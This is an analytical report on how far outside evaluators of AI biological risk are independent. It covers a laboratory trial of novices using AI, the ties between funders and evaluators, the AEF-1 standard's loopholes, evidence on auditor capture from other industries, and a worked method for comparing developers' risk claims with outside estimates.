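People in the AI group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At first, these were the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations, so blocked answers are less likely to explain this result than RAND's.

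| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled model | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the first row is very weak evidence. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

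The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave the last two rows. These suggest that AI probably helped a little, and make a very large benefit unlikely for these AI models and users. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over time that AI was helping them.

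The trial also suggests why o3 could beat virologists on the VCT while AI gave beginners so little help. In the VCT questions, an expert has already described the problem clearly, and more than two thirds of the original questions include an image. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A beginner may not know which detail matters, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

The results partly support Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected.

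A modeller could use the pooled estimate for the core tasks as the change in an attacker's probability of success. If nothing else changed, a baseline risk of 0.3% a year would rise to:

0.3% × 1.32 ≈ 0.4%

The interval around 1.32 would give a range of 0.2% to 0.7%, well below the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5%. But this range leaves out any increase in the number of people who try, and any help with planning or obtaining materials, which the trial didn't test. It also applies only to beginners using models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

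The trial gives only one data point relating test scores to laboratory success, so it can't show how much success changes as scores rise. Ho and Berg had suggested running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. Repeating this trial with current models would show whether people's success rises with the scores.

### Who paid for the trial and who helped to run it

Hong and colleagues name three funders for their study: the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. This is the laboratory study that the forum and Sentinel Bio had announced. AI developers paid for part of it through the forum, which is their industry body.

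The forum had promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the board authorised publication and included one representative each from the forum and Sentinel Bio. The paper's acknowledgements list ten board members, so two seats didn't give the funders control, but their presence meant the board wasn't fully independent of them. The funders also advised on the design but had no authority over it.

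Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the study's design and operations, as did people from SecureBio and RAND. The authors declared no competing interests. That may be accurate for them, but the declaration does not show how closely the developers were involved. The acknowledgements also list Anjali Gopal under Anthropic, which supports the earlier report that she had moved there from SecureBio.

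The trial's procedures protect against bias better than its funding arrangements do. The researchers registered their main question before they began. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the work didn't know who had used AI. The team wrote its analysis code before learning which group was which, and then published it. The researchers lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended, but they still didn't know which group was which, so they couldn't have done it to favour either side.

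Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had earlier modeled bioterrorism and estimated that AI raised the risk more than sixfold. The trial found no significant effect, which is good evidence that his earlier view didn't determine the result.

### Whether funders get the results they would like

If funding determined results, studies funded by AI developers would be reassuring and studies funded by philanthropists worried about AI would be alarming. The table compares this prediction with the actual results.

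| Work | Money or ties | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Developers' pooled fund, among others | Reassuring | Alarming |
| RAND's planning study | RAND's donors, who included Open Philanthropy | Alarming | Reassuring |
| RAND's software study | Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and others | Alarming | Mildly worrying |
| Ho and Berg | Epoch AI, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving | Alarming | Tests are weak evidence, but the risk is plausible |
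| Hong and colleagues | Developers' industry body and two philanthropic funders | Unclear | No significant difference |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment | OpenAI | Reassuring | Reassuring, but disputed |

Among the outside groups, the VCT and RAND's planning study both had results opposite to what the theory predicts. The laboratory trial can't test the theory, because almost any result would have suited somebody. Developers might have welcomed a small effect, while a funder concerned about pandemics might have expected a large one.

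It fits the evidence better when developers do the research themselves. OpenAI's experiment is one example. Another is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review with several authors from the AI developer Cohere, which concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk. But two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and many of the review's other authors were academics. Its conclusion was also reasonable given the studies available at the time.

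The type of study predicts the results better than the funder does. SecureBio, Brent and McKelvey, and Lee and colleagues tested what AI could do by itself and found reasons to worry. RAND, OpenAI, and Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI and reported small or uncertain differences. A funder who wanted to create a particular impression could therefore do so with honest research, by paying for only one type of study. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for one study of each type, which counts in its favour.

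However, the table includes only studies that reached the public. If a funder or review board had blocked an unwelcome result, it would be missing from the table, and the theory would look weaker than it is. A public list of every study a funder has started, with its planned completion date, would let outsiders see which results never appeared.

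## Rules that protect independence, and evidence on whether they work

A public list of planned studies would make unwelcome results harder to hide, but it wouldn't stop a developer from paying for a test and then editing the report, or an evaluator from testing a company she is about to join. Some groups have written rules for such cases. Pollution auditors, drug researchers and credit-rating agencies have faced similar problems for decades, and researchers have measured how serious they can get.

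### What the AEF-1 standard requires

AEF-1 is a standard for outside tests of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio is a member, and the reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes two of its staff, Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi, among the standard's authors. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, and while they know how a developer can interfere with a test, they had little reason to write a rule that would disqualify them.

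SecureBio has published how it applies the standard to its own assessments of AI models:

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Disclose payment, or the lack of it, in every public report | Readers mistaking a paid test for an unpaid one |
| Accept no pay that depends on the results | A developer buying a good result |
| Choose the methods and write the report | A developer steering the test or softening the wording |
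| Let developers remove confidential business information, but not poor results | A developer hiding bad findings as trade secrets |
| State whether any redactions affect the conclusions | Readers trusting a conclusion without knowing that evidence is missing |
| State when access was too limited | A short or restricted test passing for a thorough one |

SecureBio has added rules of its own. It keeps some questions hidden from everyone outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't tell which questions a model got wrong. For private tests that it runs itself, it also withholds the answers. These rules would have made it much less of a problem that OpenAI had many of the answers to FrontierMath. They protect less well when a developer has its own copy of a test, and developers' safety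 teams can have copies of the VCT.

AEF-1 is a poor fit for the other work these groups do, such as SaferAI's damage estimates and the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the standard's designers had tests of developers' systems in mind. AEF-1 bars the "system provider" from controlling the evaluator, but no provider asked for the estimates or the survey. For that work, it matters more who chose the experts and how much the group depends on one donor.

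### What the standard misses

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. For example, its employment check asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last week, or has an unsigned job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

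Bak-Coleman found that when METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company, but METR could still answer no to the checklist question. He learned this from METR's own disclosures, which the checklist question didn't require. Bak-Coleman also found that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job.

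The standard also doesn't explicitly ban a developer's competitor from controlling the assessor. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would assess OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could still do the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For comparison, two US heart associations let experts with ties to a competing drug company discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

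Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic and sometimes treats the checklist as the whole standard. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which a careful evaluator would take to include a job offer. But a general rule lets the person with the conflict decide whether to disclose it, and that person may honestly think it too small to mention.

According to Bak-Coleman, an evaluator can follow AEF-1 without disclosing that its donors own stakes in AI companies. This is the loophole most relevant to these five groups, and it would apply to ties such as Tallinn's and Moskovitz's early investments in Anthropic. An evaluator could close it by naming every donor who provides more than a tenth of its income and stating any AI holdings it knows those donors have.

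Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), makes a broader complaint about the forum's members, many of whom share funders and former colleagues. It also quotes a biography of Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The institute therefore has a personal tie to a frontier developer through one of its founders. The biography doesn't give dates, so it is unclear which job came first.

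### How the groups' rules compare

Before accepting a job, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It lists this as one of six questions it weighs, so it is closer to a strong preference than a fixed rule. It makes a firmer promise to disclose industry sponsorship and data-access agreements.

RAND relies more on internal review. Its standard statement on research integrity commits it to checking quality, screening projects for conflicts of interest, and naming the funders of published research. Reviewers who know the subject can catch errors that funding rules would not, though colleagues may share the same assumptions. Some papers also come out before review is complete. For example, a working paper on AI evaluations by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) carried a notice that it had not yet completed formal peer review. It helps to check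 the type of publication before citing a RAND figure.

"Unconfirmed" in the table means that public information doesn't show whether the group has a rule. The group may well have one, and a reader should ask for it.

| Group | Developer money | Control of the write-up | Staff with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Accepts it for some assessments and discloses it | Keeps control; developers see drafts | Has a conflict-of-interest policy |
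| Epoch AI | Accepts it and discloses sponsorship | Seeks full editorial independence | Unconfirmed |
| RAND | Names funders of published research | Own quality review | Screens projects and requires disclosure |
| SaferAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research | Accepts market-rate fees, but no other grants or investments from clients | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results | Excludes anyone with a financial interest |
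| METR | Refuses money from AI companies and their executives | OpenAI had to approve one 2026 post | Disclosed one evaluator's job talks |
| Transluce | May accept it, with annual disclosure | Gives funders no editorial control | Excludes developers' staff and anyone with a significant financial interest |

Apollo Research accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Unlike a fee for a particular job, a large grant can make a group dependent on its client. SecureBio's principles contain no such ban, and it accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* counts the foundation as an AI developer because substantially the same people govern it and OpenAI, so under that policy the foundation can't be treated as separate from the client.

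Transluce's funding also shows why refusing payment from companies isn't enough to protect independence. In 2025 it received no money from AI developers themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Even these figures may be incomplete, because they cover only people who worked for a developer when they gave. They would leave out someone who left Anthropic in March and donated shares in April.

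Transluce's rule is still the easiest of these to copy. SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute could each publish one percentage for funding from AI developers and another for funding from those developers' staff, without naming any donors.

### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 factories over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

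- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the audits caught at most about one violation in eight. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the rules mattered more than the auditors' characters.

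The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because pooling the money would be much easier than repeating the measurements. Nobody can measure the true yearly chance of an epidemic the way an engineer can return to a chimney and take another reading. If most of the improvement came from the repeat checks, a pooled fund without them might achieve little.

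SecureBio's paid assessments are the closest match to the Gujarat case. A developer decides who gets early access and often pays for the assessment, and a second evaluator could repeat part of the test. Published estimates from SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute are a much weaker match, since no developer is known to have commissioned them. Epoch AI's main donor isn't the subject of its work either. The Gujarat case shows that people can bend their findings to suit whoever pays them, but not that a philanthropist worried about AI has the same effect on findings as a factory owner protecting a permit.

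Another group could still check parts of an unrequested estimate by repeating them. It could recalculate SaferAI's baseline from the crime reports, or put the same questions to a second panel of experts. If costs matched those of SaferAI's first panel, a second panel for two of the nine scenarios would cost about $20,000, around 6% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for SaferAI in 2025.

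### When the sponsor designs and publishes the study

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies with others. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would:

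0.50 × 1.27 ≈ 0.64

Some of the gap may arise because companies have good reason to test the drugs most likely to succeed. But that doesn't explain the results of direct comparisons between rival drugs. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked at company-funded comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them, even though the drugs can't all be better than one another. A company can get such results without falsifying anything, for example by giving patients a poorly chosen dose of the rival drug.

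Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Peer review and careful statistics may therefore also fail to reveal a sponsor's influence on an AI study if the sponsor influenced which question the researchers asked. For example, a developer could fund only studies that test models with their safeguards on, as RAND's 2024 planning exercise did.

Unpublished results can cause a larger distortion. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to the versions published in journals. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and researchers published 37 of them. The other 36 had negative or questionable results, and 22 of these were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published as negative. Someone who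 read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the regulator judged 51% positive.

This is strong evidence for registering studies in advance, as was done for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. It applies less directly to groups that depend on one philanthropist. A drug company wants one product to look good, while a funder such as Coefficient Giving supports work on many risks and makes no product. Any bias would also probably be towards overstating the risk. The most likely problem is that a group never finishes a draft with reassuring findings, and registration would expose that too.

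### When analysts leave for companies they have rated

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each rating with another agency's rating of the same company, and found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before moving, but not of other companies they rated.

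That last result suggests that if someone leaves SecureBio for Anthropic, as Anjali Gopal did, the assessments of Anthropic's models from the last months before the move are worth rechecking. There is little reason to distrust all of that person's earlier work. Since 2010, US law has similarly required rating agencies to review an analyst's ratings of a company from the past year if she leaves to work there. An AI evaluator could easily adopt the same rule.

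Career hopes can also improve people's work. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that among analysts who rated complex financial products, investment banks tended to hire the more accurate ones, which gives analysts who want those jobs some reason to be accurate. The two findings are compatible, because someone can build a reputation for careful work and still go easy on one future employer.

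The comparison works quite well for people who test a named company's model. It works less well for Epoch AI's trend data and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, where one lenient judgement would rarely help a particular company. Epoch AI's largest known financial tie is its dependence on one philanthropist, and none of these studies can show whether that kind of dependence distorts results.

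### Other ways to choose and pay assessors

Under Gujarat's system, an auditor's income no longer depended on the factory's opinion of the auditor. There are several proposals to do the same for AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Like the forum's existing AI Safety Fund, this would protect evaluators from any one developer but still let the industry influence which questions they study.

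Pooling also doesn't settle who picks the evaluator. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, so that companies would no longer select their own assessors. That would be closer to the arrangement in Gujarat. The paper describes today's safety claims as resting entirely on developers' own tests and assessors they choose. This is largely right for tests before release, but it is an exaggeration overall, since Epoch AI scores public models without asking anyone's permission.

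Some developers accept the criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but thought pooled or government money would be better. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for funding that continues even if an evaluator's findings embarrass the company. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, and SecureBio's Nedungadi signed it in a personal capacity. The letter also calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. SecureBio's sales of training data and tests could break that condition if large enough.

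*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At level 2, they see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at level 3 or 4, so it recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers.

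The levels would help readers interpret an assessment such as SecureBio's eight-day test of GPT-5.5, because readers can't tell from the word "independent" how much SecureBio saw. They would help much less with a damage estimate or forecast. The main uncertainty there is what attackers would do with the model, and even an auditor with complete access to a developer would have to guess, for example, how many people want to start an epidemic.

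Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules to protect independence. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting certain work. A public body would oversee auditors, much as one oversees accountants in the United States. The paper's co-authors include Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla, SaferAI's Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their organisations could gain work if auditing spreads, although they would also have to obey the rules.

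For unrequested estimates, a funder could borrow the idea of assignment by giving the same question to two groups with different donors, having them work separately, and publishing both answers on the same day. Agreement wouldn't prove much, because the groups might still share experts or sources, but a large disagreement would show that at least one method was unreliable.

### Costs, scarce experts and political pressure

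Each of these rules costs money. The central pool in Duflo and colleagues' experiment paid auditors more than factories normally did, and the repeat measurements cost extra. Hiring a second evaluator to test an AI model could nearly double the cost of the test. Checking a random fifth of the results would be cheaper, and evaluators wouldn't know in advance which results would be checked.

Strict rules on company ties would also shrink the supply of experts. SaferAI's panel had only nine members. If a rule had excluded a third of the people invited, and the rest had accepted at the same rate, the panel would have had about six. Excluding experts only from judgements about companies they have ties to, as Apollo Research's rule already does, would lose far fewer of them.

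Public funding exposes evaluators to political pressure. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement. A government that disliked the movement could refuse to fund them, however good their work is. A government could also prefer evaluators who find little danger in an industry it wants to promote. Even an existing contract, such as the European one that SecureBio and SaferAI share, may not survive a change of political leadership. Groups with several unrelated funders would be safer than those that depend on one government or one philanthropist.

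Developers may resist as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments can support developers' own teams "where appropriate". Companies have secrets worth protecting, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends security measures such as vetting evaluators and logging what they do. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment.

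### What the White House accord requires of auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement calls for four layers of safeguards: internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The agreement creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

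Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company is also due to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor that starts promptly will therefore either have no settled standards to check against or be present while the company writes them.

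Under the second possibility, a firm would judge controls it helped to design, a conflict that Desai (2026) warns about in *Schellman CEO*. She also points out that the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but her criticism of the accord is fair.

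Each company will hire its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The auditor will report to a committee of the company's board, so the public may not see what it finds. The auditor's task is narrower than estimating misuse risk, because a safeguard can work as the company intended and still leave a serious danger. A company could choose an evaluator that follows AEF-1, but hiring one with no published rules would also keep its promise.

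## How to use an outside figure to check a developer

An auditor can confirm that a company's safeguards are switched on without estimating how much danger remains. To check what a developer says about that danger, a reader can compare its claim with an outside figure. The two will often seem to conflict only because they describe different things, so it helps to go in this order:

1. Match the harm, the period, the model version and the safeguards.
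2. Find out which inputs to the outside figure came from the developer.
3. Compare ranges instead of single numbers.
4. Find the step where the two sides differ.
5. Ask whether a tie could explain the difference, and in which direction.

### Matching the figures and finding their inputs

A safety claim can go out of date as soon as a company has a newer model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the claim covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI, by contrast, uses most of GPT-5.5's safety results as evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

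Two scores can just as easily reflect different safeguards. For SecureBio's April assessment, OpenAI turned off GPT-5.5's filters, while GPT-5.4's score included its filters. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but because of this difference, SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts once released.

A developer's filters may also not cover some users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic didn't run those filters on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to, from May 2025 to April 2026. The numbers came from Anthropic's own report. Without that report, an outside modeller who assumed the filters covered everyone would probably never have learned that they didn't.

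The same estimate can appear in two versions with different figures. Righetti writes in his full report on bioterrorism that AI could raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths. The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. Anyone who cites a figure should say which version it comes from.

The second step matters because an outside figure built on a developer's own test score can't show that the score was wrong. SaferAI took some of its benchmark scores from developers' system cards. If a developer gave its model too little time on a hacking test, the score would be too low, and so would SaferAI's damage estimate.

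Outside testers also depend on what the developer lets them use, and for how long. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI did let some testers use model versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. Some models have no outside test to consult. For example, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks.

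### A worked example

Suppose a developer says that its new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a risk of 0.3% for 2028, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. The added risk is:

1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2 percentage points

The institute asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so this implies at least:

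0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 extra expected deaths a year

The developer's claim implies at least 100, so the outside figure is twelve times as large.

The true number of extra deaths could be far above the minimum of 1,200, because an epidemic that passes the threshold might kill millions. Righetti assumed that an epidemic that takes off would kill about 2.5 million people. His added probability is smaller than the institute's, but his estimate of 12,000 extra deaths is ten times the minimum.

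The 1.2 points are also a difference between two medians, which may not equal the median of the increases that individual experts expect from AI. The three invented experts in the earlier table had the same two medians, but the median of their individual increases was only 0.5 points. If the real panel resembled them, the minimum would be 500 deaths a year.

The safeguards make a bigger difference. The developer is probably describing its model with filters on, while the institute's 1.5% comes from a question about what AI can do. With private weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders, the median expert put the risk at 0.4%, even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That is just 0.1 points above the 0.3%. The same panel can seem to support the developer's figure or to contradict it by a factor of twelve, depending on whether these safeguards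 are assumed. But no developer can make its rivals keep their weights private or make DNA companies screen their customers, so the developer should say if its figure depends on those measures.

The two sides may also be counting different things. The institute asked about AI in general, while a developer may count only the risk its model adds beyond that of models people can already use. If several rivals sell equally capable models, each could truthfully say it adds almost nothing, even if together they add 1.2 points.

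### How far the answer moves with the panel

Other people have estimated similar risks, though their questions differed.

| Who estimated | What AI can do | Risk without it | Risk with it | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's 2025 experts | Match top virologists on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| Institute's 2025 experts | Help half of non-experts make influenza virus, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
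| Righetti | Coach people through laboratory work and planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Parry and colleagues' panel | Raise novices' success in the laboratory from 5% to 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 |

Righetti's figures cover only lone attackers and very small groups, but he counts epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people. His reviewers read a draft with his estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his.

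The institute's 2022 tournament shows how much the type of forecaster can matter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted its forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population into yearly rates. Up to 2030, the superforecasters' rate was 0.04% and the experts' was 0.18%. From 2030 to 2050, the rates were 0.06% and 0.35%. The experts' rates were about four and a half to six times as high. If the same gap applied to the 1.2 points, a panel of superforecasters would have given between 0.2 and 0.3 points. In the 2025 study, however, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers.

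Forecasters also change their estimates when they see new evidence. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the 15 people in Parry and colleagues' panel who had best predicted them lowered their median forecast from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Righetti found much more uncertainty within each group than difference between groups. His 90% range for the risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the bottom of that range equals his middle estimate without AI. Under his model, the developer could be right that the increase is small, but it could also be far larger than 1.2 percentage points.

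Righetti's model is useful for the fourth step because he published its assumptions. He assumes that AI coaching would raise the number of people able to make a known virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. He also assumes that science graduates would be twice as likely to try. He does not change the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic. A developer that claims only 0.1 points probably disagrees with the first two assumptions, and a reader can ask for its evidence on each.

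The best evidence for the first assumption is the trial with 153 novices. Applying its pooled estimate to a baseline of 0.3% added about 0.1 percentage points, the same as the developer's claim. The disagreement may then depend on whether newer models help beginners more than mid-2025 models did, and whether more people would attempt an attack. Repeating the trial could answer the first question fairly quickly, but the second is much harder to study.

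### Whether funding could explain the difference

Funding alone could explain the gap only if it had inflated the institute's estimate of added risk twelvefold. Suppose that pressure to please a worried funder had raised both answers by half. The unbiased figures would be 0.2% and 1.0%, and the difference of 0.8 points would still be eight times the developer's claim. Adding safeguards to the question reduced the estimate much more than this correction would, and some of the other panels gave less than half of the institute's 1.2 points.

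Raising the answers by half is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a philanthropic funder's beliefs change an estimate of this kind. A funder could also influence the estimate through the choice of panel and scenarios, so asking how many panelists came from each recruitment source is more useful than asking whether the institute's staff are loyal to Coefficient Giving.

Whether the outside figure is higher or lower than the developer's doesn't show who is biased. It would be higher if the institute were exaggerating the danger to please its donors, if the developer were playing it down to sell its model, or if both were happening.

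Outside testers also face the suspicion that they soften findings to keep their access and fees. SecureBio's summary of its GPT-5.5 assessment praises the model's refusals, which could be read as softening, and warns about expert attackers, which could be read as exaggeration. Both the praise and the warning are judgements, so the measurements are a better check. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full VCT and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. That supports a warning about the model's knowledge, but doesn't show that an attacker would succeed.

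The next assessment gives some evidence against both suspicions. SecureBio reported in a single sentence that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. A tester trying to please OpenAI would have wanted to play down the refusal rate, and one trying to alarm donors could have left out the result on safe prompts.

### Six questions for five outputs

The table applies six questions to one piece of work from each group, so each judgement is about that work and not the whole organisation.

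| Question | SaferAI's cyberattack estimates | The institute's 2025 epidemic forecasts | SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment | Brent and McKelvey's paper for RAND | Ho and Berg's article for Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: does a funder have a stake? | Unclear: the list of funders is incomplete | Mixed: no known developer money, but a funder worried about catastrophe | Weak: OpenAI paid, and a large grant from its foundation was pending | Unclear: RAND's web page for the paper names no funder | Mixed: one funder dominates, and some developers are clients |
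| Access: was it free and sufficient? | Mixed: needed no permission, but used only public scores | Good: a survey needs no developer's permission | Mixed: filters were off, but only for eight days | Good: used publicly available models | Weak: developers had published little about private tests |
| People: do those involved have ties? | Unclear: the nine panelists are anonymous | Mixed: one author works at SecureBio, whose test it used | Unclear: SecureBio may have supplied data for the model | Good: no known developer ties | Mixed: SecureBio staff commented on an article that praised its test |
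| Expertise: do they know the subject? | Mixed: human experts for one scenario, a language model for eight | Mixed: strong on biology, weaker on AI | Good: three biologists with 36 years of laboratory work between them | Mixed: detailed on laboratory skills, but no trial with beginners | Good: the subject is AI tests, which Epoch AI also builds |
| Reproducibility: can others repeat it? | Good: published its inputs, and its full working for one scenario | Mixed: others can repeat the survey, but events can't yet settle it | Weak: private questions and unreleased model versions | Mixed: named models, but judging their answers takes an expert | Good: relies mostly on published documents |
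| Record: how has earlier or later work held up? | Unclear: nobody has compared the estimates with later attacks | Mixed: the panel was at least five years out on the VCT, and the institute said so | Good: SecureBio also criticised OpenAI's next model | Mixed: RAND has published reassuring and alarming results, but neither has faced a real test | Mixed: Epoch AI was slow to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath |

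A total score would be misleading, because how much each answer matters depends on how the reader wants to use the work. For example, OpenAI's payment to SecureBio is a good reason to be cautious about SecureBio's praise for GPT-5.5's refusals, but a poor reason to doubt its criticisms.

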